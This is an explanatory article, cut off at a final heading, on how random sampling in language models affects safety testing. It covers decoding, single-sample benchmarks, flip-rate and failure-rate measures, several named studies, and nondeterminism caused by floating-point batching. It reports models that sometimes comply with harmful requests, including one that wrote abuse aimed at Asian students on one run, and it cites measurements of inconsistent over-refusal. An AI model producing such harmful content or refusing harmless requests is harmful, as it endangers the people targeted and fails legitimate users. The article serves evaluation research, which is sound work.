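# Random variation in language model outputs and what it means for safety testing

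## How a language model picks its words and how a safety test scores them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, it produces a response one small piece at a time, and in ordinary use it chooses each piece by a random draw. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses. These usually differ only in wording, but sometimes they differ in substance, and a model that refuses a harmful request on one occasion carries it out on the next. Developers, governments and independent researchers test whether models carry out harmful requests by sending them such requests and scoring the responses. If they collect one response per request, each score depends on a single randomly generated response.

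### From scores to tokens

The small pieces are tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Before each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, based on all the text so far: the prompt, any instructions from the operator, and whatever part of the response already exists. Practitioners call these scores logits. They can be negative and they do not add up to one, so a formula named softmax turns them into probabilities:

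p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the person running the model can often set. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the scaled scores and spreads probability more evenly across tokens, while a lower one concentrates it on the token with the highest score.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-support assistant with a vocabulary of four tokens. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 in every column below.

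| Next token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | at temperature 1 | at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask a question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Changing the temperature changes the tokens' relative probabilities but not their ranking. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so the top token is about 33 times as likely as the bottom one at temperature 1 and less than 6 times as likely at temperature 2. A higher temperature raises the probabilities of the least likely tokens by the largest factor.

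Once the model has computed a probability for each possible next token, greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, without a random draw. Users normally request it by setting the temperature to zero. The temperature formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software usually treats zero as an instruction to use greedy decoding. In principle, greedy decoding gives the same response on every run, though numerical effects in the computers that serve a model can still change it.

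The alternative is to sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Sampling from the full vocabulary can make the text incoherent, because the vocabulary includes a long tail of implausible tokens. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) formally defines two common remedies. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2 and temperature 1, the toy assistant would look up the order with probability 0.76 and escalate with probability 0.24. Top-p sampling, from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the toy assistant keeps three tokens at temperature 1 but only two at temperature 0.5. In a real model, the set can range from one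 token to about a thousand, depending on how concentrated the probability is on a few tokens. Either rule can set an unlikely token's probability to zero, in which case sampling at those settings will never produce it.

Computers draw each token using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its starting value, the seed. The tokens divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as its token's probability. The generator produces a number in that interval, and the token whose segment contains the number becomes the next token. In the toy case at temperature 1, 0.30 selects "look up the order" and 0.90 selects "ask a question". Sampling again with the same seed, the same probabilities and the same sequence of draws produces the same response. Fixing the seed doesn't change the probabilities, and a different seed may produce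 a different response.

Testers cannot always control the decoding settings temperature, top-k and top-p. Changing them has no effect on Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models. Anyone testing such a model has to use the settings the provider has fixed.

### From tokens to whole responses

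Each chosen token joins the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the next step from the longer text. An early token therefore changes the probabilities of everything after it. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(response) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A prompt, together with a model and its decoding settings, defines a probability distribution over whole responses. The distribution is far too large to write out. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens.

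For safety, the important quantity is the total probability of harmful responses. In an invented example, a model's response to a harmful request opens like a refusal with probability 0.94, and those responses never go on to help. Five in six of the other responses are harmful. The probability of a harmful answer is then 0.06 × 5/6, or 0.05, and the model refuses in some form 19 times in 20. Real responses can branch at any token, including late ones, but the same kind of arithmetic applies.

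### From a response to a label

In a safety test, a model receives a prompt and returns a sampled response, which a grader examines and labels, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the simplest evaluations similarly, as a prompt, a response and grading logic. The grader can be a person, code that searches for set phrases, or another language model working from written criteria. Many papers call a language model used this way a judge. A judge's output can also vary from run to run, so chance can affect both the response and its label.

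A safety test can easily repeat the grading without generating new responses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) paired 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark whose categories include hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, with responses from four models. Dropping three cases left 141 prompt-response pairs. Three grader models then labelled each pair eight times under every combination of five instruction versions and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls. This repetition measures variation in the grading, but because the responses stayed fixed, the experiment cannot show how often the four models would have answered differently.

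In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had graders sort responses into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. To get a yes-or-no result from these labels, a tester must decide whether partial compliance counts as safe or unsafe. A response that the test counts as unsafe is a failure.

The failure rate of a prompt, p, is the probability that one response to it is a failure, for a given model at stated decoding settings. (This p is not the threshold in top-p sampling.) Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability. They score each response 1 if it shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it does not, and define p as the average score over the model's whole distribution of responses. A single response can only score 0 or 1, but p can lie anywhere between them. Many of the prompts they examined had a p above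 0 but below 0.01.

A Bernoulli variable equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, models each response as a Bernoulli variable, where 1 means a failure and p depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. The variable's mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and zero when the model always or never fails. The paper estimates p as the number of failures divided by the number of responses. This estimate relies on independent attempts, meaning that once the prompt and settings are fixed, the outcome of one attempt does not affect another. The natural way to arrange this is to send the prompt in a new conversation each time.

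### One response to a prompt refused 19 times in 20

If the grader makes no mistakes, the model's failure rate on the earlier request, which it refuses 19 times in 20, is p = 0.05. This is a long-run proportion, so a tester who saw 19 refusals in a single batch of 20 would know p only roughly.

A single-sample test draws one response per prompt. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, the test has a 95% chance of recording a refusal and a 5% chance of recording a failure. The estimated failure rate for that prompt is therefore either 0% or 100%, although the true rate is 5%. How often the result misleads readers depends on how they interpret it.

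- Someone who reads a recorded refusal as "the model refuses this request" will be misled 95% of the time. If 1,000 people send the prompt, about 50 of them can expect a harmful answer.
- Someone who only wants the model's usual behaviour will be misled 5% of the time, when the one recorded response happens to be the harmful one. Larsen's study offers a real figure for roughly this reading: for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, one response agreed with the label based on many responses 92.5% of the time.
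- Someone who wants an estimate of p gets one that is right on average, since 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. But any single test is off by 0.05 or, one time in 20, by 0.95.

Two laboratories that each run the test once have a 9.5% chance (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) of getting different results. If their results differ, neither laboratory has made an error, and neither result is more correct than the other.

Safety benchmarks nonetheless typically collect one response per prompt, often at temperature zero, as Broadwater describes. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) make a similar complaint about benchmark evaluations in general in *Beyond the Singular*. Greedy decoding does not solve the problem. For the example prompt, it would probably produce a refusal on every repetition, which would look like perfect reliability, but the 5% would remain for anyone who uses the model with sampling on. Messing makes the general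 point that output at temperature zero hides the variation that sampling would reveal.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has begun to issue official guidance on testing. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to run several trials per test item and to document temperature, top-p and top-k. However, the guidance mostly covers what models can do and excludes refusal testing.

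### Four things that go by the name of variance

Papers on evaluation use "variance" and "noise" for several kinds of difference, and a result about one kind may not apply to the others.

- Responses to one prompt differ, with the model, the text and the settings all held fixed. For a yes-or-no label this is the p(1 − p) above, and it is the only kind at work when a tester sends the same prompt again.
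- Prompts differ from each other. One request may have a failure rate of 0.05, another of zero and a third of 0.6.
- Wordings of one request differ. To the model a rephrased or reformatted request is simply another prompt, with its own failure rate. The effect can be large: Messing cites an experiment in which formatting alone moved a model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, although that was on questions with right answers and not on harmful requests.
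- Training runs differ. A developer who trains the same design twice from different random seeds gets two models, and each may have its own failure rate on the example prompt. People who use one released model never meet this variation.

The vocabulary is not settled. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "prediction noise" for differences between answers to one question, but allows prompt formatting and training seeds to contribute to it too. What Wang calls "data noise" comes from the choice of questions. The two add up by a standard identity, the law of total variance, which for failure rates reads:

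total variance = variance of p between prompts + average of p(1 − p) within prompts

A tester who runs each prompt once and averages the results can't tell whether the failures are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few. Consider two sets of 100 harmful requests. In the first, every request has a failure rate of 0.05. In the second, the model always refuses 95 requests and always complies with the other five. A test that samples one response per request should find about five failures in either set. The total variance is 0.0475 in both, but it lies entirely within prompts in the first set and entirely between prompts in the second. If the tester runs the test again, the second set produces the same five failures, and a developer can study those requests to find out what is wrong. The first set usually produces different failures, because every request is equally likely to fail.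 The chance that no request fails in both runs is nearly four in five.

Real benchmarks show the same contrast in milder form. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question than they were on questions about whether an argument is logically valid, but their results varied more from one question to the next.

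NIST also distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A tester who reports an average failure rate has to choose between the same two kinds of claim. If the claim covers only the 100 requests in the test, differences between those requests add no uncertainty, and with enough responses per request the measured average will be as close to the true average as the tester wants. If the claim is about harmful requests in general, the chance selection of those 100 requests adds uncertainty that more responses to the same requests will not remove.

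## Measuring how much safety behaviour varies on one prompt

To find out how much of the variation in a model's answers occurs between answers to the same prompt, a tester has to send each prompt several times. This produces a list of labels for each prompt, such as 19 refusals and one harmful answer. Researchers summarise these lists in different ways, so "instability" may mean different things in different papers.

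### Five summaries of the same labels

If the grader labels f of n responses to a prompt as failures, the estimated failure rate p is f/n and the estimated variance is p(1 − p). Researchers also use three other measures.

- The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changes at least once across the n responses. It describes a set of prompts, since any single prompt either flips or doesn't.
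- A majority-agreement index is the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label. Larsen calls this the Safety Stability Index and uses three labels, so it can run from 1/3 to 1.
- The entropy of the labels is −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the share of responses with a given label and the sum runs over the labels. It is 0 bits when all responses agree, 1 bit for an even split between two labels and about 1.58 bits for an even split among three.

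For 20 responses to one prompt, with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the measures come out like this:

| Failures in 20 | Estimated failure rate | Estimated variance | Does the prompt flip? | Majority agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | yes | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | yes | 0.95 | 0.29 |
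| 20 | 1.00 | 0 | no | 1.00 | 0 |

Only the failure rate differs between the top and bottom rows. A model that complies with every harmful request is perfectly stable by the other four measures, so a stability score should be reported with a failure rate. The flip rate is also the same whether a prompt produces one failure in 20 or ten in 20.

The variance, the index and the entropy rank prompts in the same order when there are two labels, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, 20 responses split 11, 9 and 0 have the same index as 20 split 11, 5 and 4 (0.55), but the entropies are 0.99 and 1.44 bits. With a single response per prompt, the estimated variance and entropy are zero and the index is 1 for every model, however much its responses vary.

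It also matters whether the tester repeated the same prompt or reworded it. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) computes the entropy of refusals by two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and finds it lower for GPT-4o. But the models were answering reworded versions of each request, so the entropy measures sensitivity to wording, not the randomness of sampling.

All five measures ignore changes in the text that don't change the label, and such changes are far more common than flips. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports repeated runs with greedy decoding in which 12% to 58% of responses were byte-identical and the verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Larsen saw the same pattern at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text on all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and its label changed on 5.1%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text for 17.6% of prompts, and its label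 changed on 9.2%. Counting differences in wording would greatly overstate how often a model's safety behaviour changes.

### Larsen's experiment on four small models

The figures here come from the October 2026 revision of Larsen's *The Instability of Safety*; earlier versions give different figures. The experiment used 876 harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385), without any jailbreak text. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Top-p and top-k sampling were off. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

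The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once. The middle columns each use five responses per request, and the last column uses all 20.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
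| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The average flip rate across the models rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at temperature 1.0, though Qwen 3's rate barely changed above 0.3. Some of the flips at temperature zero come from the grader rather than the model.

For most of the requests that flipped, at least 16 of the 20 responses still had the same label. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 did, which means an index below 0.8. By that standard, 6.7% to 12.0% of requests were unstable. A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to its stability. Qwen 3 refused most often, in 92.5% of responses, but tied for the lowest average index (0.938), while Gemma refused least often, in 78.5%, and had the highest (0.965). Four models are too few to establish a general relationship, but these results show that a model can refuse more often than another and still be less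 stable.

The headline range of 18% to 28% counts any change among three labels, including changes between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as full compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. Most safety tests use only two labels, safe and unsafe, so these lower rates are the better comparison for them.

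Instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and found 112 for copyrighted text. Their average index was 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. One drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Hacking requests had an average index of 0.862, with 22% unstable, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent when it is unclear whether an answer does harm, which fits this pattern. The exact percentages call for some caution, though, because they imply about 132 unstable requests in the copyright, hacking and misinformation categories alone, while the highest overall share Larsen reports for any model, 14.3%, amounts to only 125. Perhaps some requests fell into more than one category.

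Because flips are concentrated in certain categories, the overall flip rate can mislead. A reader who hears that a quarter of harmful requests flip may picture a model that sometimes explains how to build a weapon, when many of the flips concern whether to reproduce a passage from a book. A flip rate for each category would be more informative.

Larsen also found that requests with more compliance had a lower index, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Some correlation of this kind is close to inevitable, because in a model that mostly refuses, a request with any compliance has mixed labels unless the model complies nearly every time.

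### Why three samples are often too few

Larsen used the responses from Llama 3.1 8B, this time graded by the larger Llama 3.1 70B, to estimate how many samples a tester needs. For each request, Larsen drew random subsets of the 20 responses and checked whether each subset's majority label matched that of all 20. Subsets of one response matched 92.5% of the time, subsets of three 95.1%, subsets of five 96.3% and subsets of ten 97.8%.

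At a fixed temperature, the reference was the majority of five responses. One response matched it 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Three responses matched it 99.7% of the time at temperature zero and 94.8% at temperature 1.0. Based on these numbers, Larsen advises taking one sample with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures. The paper's closing recommendations set a minimum of three.

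There are some technical reasons to discount the percentages. They come from one small model. Each subset is also drawn from the responses that determine the reference label, so three responses out of five are more likely to match it than three new responses would be. The 92.5% is the average stability index, because a randomly chosen response matches the majority label exactly as often as that label occurs, so it isn't an independent finding about reliability.

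The larger problem is the target. The majority label says what a model usually does, and a tester who wants to know that can reasonably stop at three. But a model that gives a harmful answer one time in 20 has "safe" as its majority label, and a tester who reports that label correctly has missed the failure altogether. For a prompt with p = 0.05, independent attempts and a grader that makes no mistakes, the chances are:

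| Responses | Majority label is "safe" | At least one failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 14% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 23% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 40% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 64% |

With three responses, the tester gets a "safe" majority 99% of the time and sees no failure 86% of the time. Collecting more responses makes a failure more likely to appear, but scoring the test by majority vote hides rare failures. Larsen recommends majority voting for high-stakes decisions, and it can help an operator who generates several answers and releases only one that agrees with the majority.

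Larsen's own data include many cases in which a model fully complies with a request only occasionally. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%), across four models, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. By Larsen's estimate, 69% of those 454 would take five attempts or fewer on average to produce full compliance. In the other 140 or so, the model complied in fewer than one response in five, so a majority vote over the 20 responses would record none of them as compliance. Three samples are enough to answer Larsen's question about the usual label, at least at low temperatures, but too few to support a claim that a model reliably refuses a request.

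### Flip rates depend on the number of samples

A prompt flips if its responses include both labels, so for independent attempts the chance is

P(flip) = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

For the same model, a prompt with p = 0.05 has a 9.5% chance of flipping with two responses, 23% with five and 64% with 20. With enough responses, every prompt whose p is above 0 and below 1 will flip, even one that fails once in a million attempts. Readers can therefore interpret a flip rate only if they know the number of responses per prompt, and can compare flip rates from two studies only if both used the same number. The estimated failure rate doesn't have this problem, because its expected value is p for any number of responses, and extra responses only make it more precise.

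In Larsen's table, Llama's flip rate was 23.6% at temperature 1.0 and 27.3% for all temperatures pooled, but pooling gave four times as many chances to observe a flip. Comparisons between the four single-temperature columns are fair because each used five responses, and comparisons between models within a column are also fair.

When results are pooled across temperatures, the 20 responses no longer come from one distribution. A model could refuse a request every time at temperature zero and comply every time at 1.0, so the pooled labels would flip even though they did not vary at either setting. Pooling can also hide a high failure rate at one temperature. If a prompt's failure rate is 0 at temperatures 0 and 0.3, 0.04 at 0.7 and 0.16 at 1.0, the pooled rate is 0.05. The chance of a flip in 20 responses is 66%, almost the same as for a prompt with a rate of 0.05 throughout, but someone using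 the model at temperature 1.0 faces a failure rate more than three times the pooled one. Pooled figures are useful for finding prompts on which the model's behaviour varies, but to estimate risk, a tester needs the results at the temperature people will actually use.

### Broadwater's hundred responses per prompt

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, kept temperatures separate and took many more responses at each. The method's name comes from reliability engineering, where engineers expose electronic parts to heat or vibration so that faults show up sooner. Here the stresses are repetition and sampling temperature. Broadwater aims to predict the number of failures in use by multiplying each prompt's estimated failure rate by the expected number of queries.

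The study used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark built from regulations and company policies. (The shorter account of the same study gives about 225 prompts.) The study tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3N E4B. In the shallow test, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature zero. In the deep test, it answered 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses.

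In the shallow test, 14.4% of responses failed on average, according to Broadwater's shorter account. Three models had failure rates of roughly 7% to 11%, and the fourth had a rate of 31.9%. For 81.7% of the combinations of model and prompt, none of the three responses failed. In the deep test at temperature zero, Gemma's failure rate was 19.5% and GPT-OSS's was 7.8%, but their safety scores in the shallow test had been nearly equal, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can make two models look alike even when one fails two and a half times as often as the other.

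The number of responses per prompt can't explain a gap that large by itself. The scoring gives 1 point to a safe response, half a point to one that doesn't clearly refuse, and nothing to a harmful or incoherent one. Applying it to the labels from the deep test gives Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Three responses per prompt should give the same score on average as 100, but with more noise. For 270 responses that noise is around 0.02, while Gemma's score differs by 0.10 between the two tests. Something else must have changed, perhaps the grading or the prompts.

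The expected failure rate is the same at three responses as at 100, but the share of prompts with at least one observed failure rises with the number of responses, for the same reason that flip rates rise. The shorter account also confuses these two quantities in its claims that failure probabilities rise with the number of samples and that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. In the fuller account, which is more careful, the averages are already above zero with one response and stabilise as more are added.

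The study offers a better-supported lesson about what counts as a failure. Under Broadwater's main definition, a failure is any response that isn't both safe and coherent, including gibberish. The fuller account recalculates the failure rates at temperature zero under narrower definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
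| Also responses that don't explicitly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Every row uses the same responses. Gibberish, which is more a quality problem than a danger, makes up more than three quarters of GPT-OSS's failures under the broad definition. Most of Gemma's failures are responses without an explicit refusal. The grader must apply that label even to a safe or academic reply to a harmful request if the reply doesn't decline. Sending Gemma 100,000 queries like these would produce about 5,400 harmful answers under the narrow definition and 19,500 "failures" under the broad one, which a reader could easily mistake for harmful answers.

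Broadwater's shorter account also reports that deeper sampling changed the models' ranking. But of the two models with detailed figures, GPT-OSS did better than Gemma in the shallow test and under all three definitions. Only the size of the difference varied, by a great deal.

### Repeating a whole benchmark

Many readers of a safety test care about its total score, not individual prompts. Random variation only partly averages out over hundreds of prompts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much remains in the total score. The researchers tested small models from Meta and Mistral, both as released and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). They ran the same 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark five times on the same model at temperature 0.7.

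The five scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Fraser and colleagues concluded that a "lucky" or "unlucky" run could change a researcher's interpretation. In one example, a user asked a fine-tuned model for abuse aimed at Asian students. The model rebuked the user on one run and wrote the abuse on another.

The spread may be wider because fine-tuning moves prompts from near-certain refusal towards a 50% chance of refusal, which increases the variance for each prompt, p(1 − p), and so the noise in the total. With an average p(1 − p) of 0.1, five runs of a 440-prompt test would typically span about 3.5 percentage points. With the maximum of 0.25, they would span about 5.5. The same paper's more striking contrast, harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82, is between models trained with different seeds, so it doesn't measure repeatability on a single model.

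A spread of a few points is enough to reorder models that are close together. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested four versions of a model twice on the same 200 prompts, using greedy decoding and one response per prompt. One run produced 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe responses. The other run ranked the four versions differently, and one version looked safer than the baseline in one run but less safe in the other. The researchers therefore used eight responses per prompt for their main results. They had also re-graded the saved responses from one run five times, but this did not reveal the instability because the responses stayed the same.

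### Frontier models in 2026

The open models in these experiments are small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Measurements on the leading models of 2026 use different designs, so their results can't be compared directly with Larsen's 18% to 28%.

The closest match is *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026 it tested 19 models on 15 clearly harmful biology requests, sending each request five times at temperature 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times: four Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 36 times and Mistral Large 3 once. A middling total like Qwen3 Next's doesn't show how much the answers varied on any one request. Qwen3 Next may have given mixed answers to all 15 requests, or it may have always refused seven, refused an eighth once and never refused the rest.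 The perfect scores do show that not every model switches between refusing and complying on blatantly harmful requests, at least within five attempts.

The same project's main set of 141 research prompts, which range from harmless to dual-use, allows a tighter estimate for two of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed on whether to refuse in only 6 of 703 matched trials, and these differences disappear when Weidener and colleagues take the majority label over five trials. If responses are independent, two models must disagree at least as often as the sum of their variances. The average variance, p(1 − p), for these two models is therefore at most about 0.4% on these prompts, compared with 4.75% for a prompt that fails one time in 20. But on the 15 harmful requests, all of the Claude refusals came from a content filter around the model, so some of this consistency may be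 due to the filter.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, collected harmless but borderline prompts that a model had refused once and sent each of them four more times in fresh conversations. The new answers included both refusals and non-refusals for 10.1% of prompts with Claude Opus 5, 15.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.9% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol. These figures measure variation in over-refusal, and only on prompts chosen because of an earlier refusal. They also depend heavily on the rule for handling disagreements between two graders. Under other defensible rules, the figure for GPT-5.6 sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%. Jordan treats the percentages as order-of-magnitude estimates and advises against using them to rank models.

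*BARC-Bench* (2026) tests models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, and counts the tasks on which a model avoided every safety violation in all five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so on 72.7% of the 110 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. The remaining tasks include both those with mixed results and those that had a violation every time, so GPT-6 Astra's flip rate over five attempts is at most 27.3% and could be much lower.

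Even a few repeat runs may not show how much a model's results vary. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on 30 engineering problems, each with a flaw that made it unsolvable, and counted how many each model rejected. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28. In a later run, Opus 5's count dropped by more than the range of its first three. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its answers had always varied more than three runs could show.

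## Why answers can differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same response to a prompt every time, but on real servers it often doesn't, as Larsen's repeated runs showed. It involves no random draw, so the difference must arise when the computer calculates the token scores. Small rounding differences in the calculation occasionally change which token scores highest.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

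Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. The second step does the same, so the total is 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the first step gives 0.8. The second gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

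Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example of a sum that depends on the order of addition in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078 when 1 is added. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total that rounds back down to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total. Other sums still depend on order in FP32, but by much smaller amounts.

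### Other people's requests change the order

A model computes its scores from very long sums on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many additions at once. When a model generates text, the programs that do this arithmetic on the chip, known as kernels, rarely add numbers in the order they arrive. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, therefore rejected the common explanation that results vary with which part of the chip finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same responses.

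A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the batch size can change the order in which a kernel adds four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone in its batch, the kernel splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, both processors already have enough work, so one processor handles the whole sum and computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

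Thinking Machines Lab calls a kernel batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on the size of the batch. Most kernels lack this property, and the lab identifies this as the main reason nearly all language model services give varying answers at temperature zero. The problem isn't specific to GPUs. Users can't see or control the batch size because they can't see the other requests.

### A near-tie turns a rounding error into a different text

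Most rounding differences don't change a greedy response because the top token leads by a wide margin, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at a point where two greedy BF16 runs on the same question split. "Know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. The change fits a drop of 0.125 in the score of "know" with the other scores unchanged. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the smallest possible rounding difference for scores in that range was probably enough to change the word.

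Once two responses differ by a token, they have different texts to continue, and they can drift further apart with every token. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3 235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per response. There were 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

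Greedy decoding switches tokens only at a near-tie, so the model probably gave the two continuations similar probabilities. The 992 to 8 split presumably reflects how the requests were batched, rather than a 0.8% probability for "New York City". Similarly, Broadwater's 100 responses per prompt at temperature zero show how often failures appeared under that experiment's serving conditions. That rate may be far from the failure rate for people who sample at temperatures above zero.

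Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities vary between runs. They ran ten exam questions on four small models, varying the other questions in each batch, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the generated texts diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The pattern was similar for all four models and on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

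The softmax formula accounts for the calm at the two ends. If rounding shifts one token's score by a small amount δ, at temperature 1 its probability q changes by about q(1 − q)δ. A shift of 0.125 moves a token from 0.50 to 0.53, but from 0.01 only to 0.011. (The formula also predicts a peak in the middle, whereas Fu and colleagues found roughly equal variation from 0.1 to 0.9.)

In safety tests, a refusal that the model begins with near certainty should persist when the batch size changes. The responses that could change are those to requests where refusing and complying are about equally likely. Rounding also affects responses at higher temperatures because it shifts the probabilities from which the server samples, but the shift is small for a rare failure that depends on one unlikely token.

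### Precision and benchmark scores

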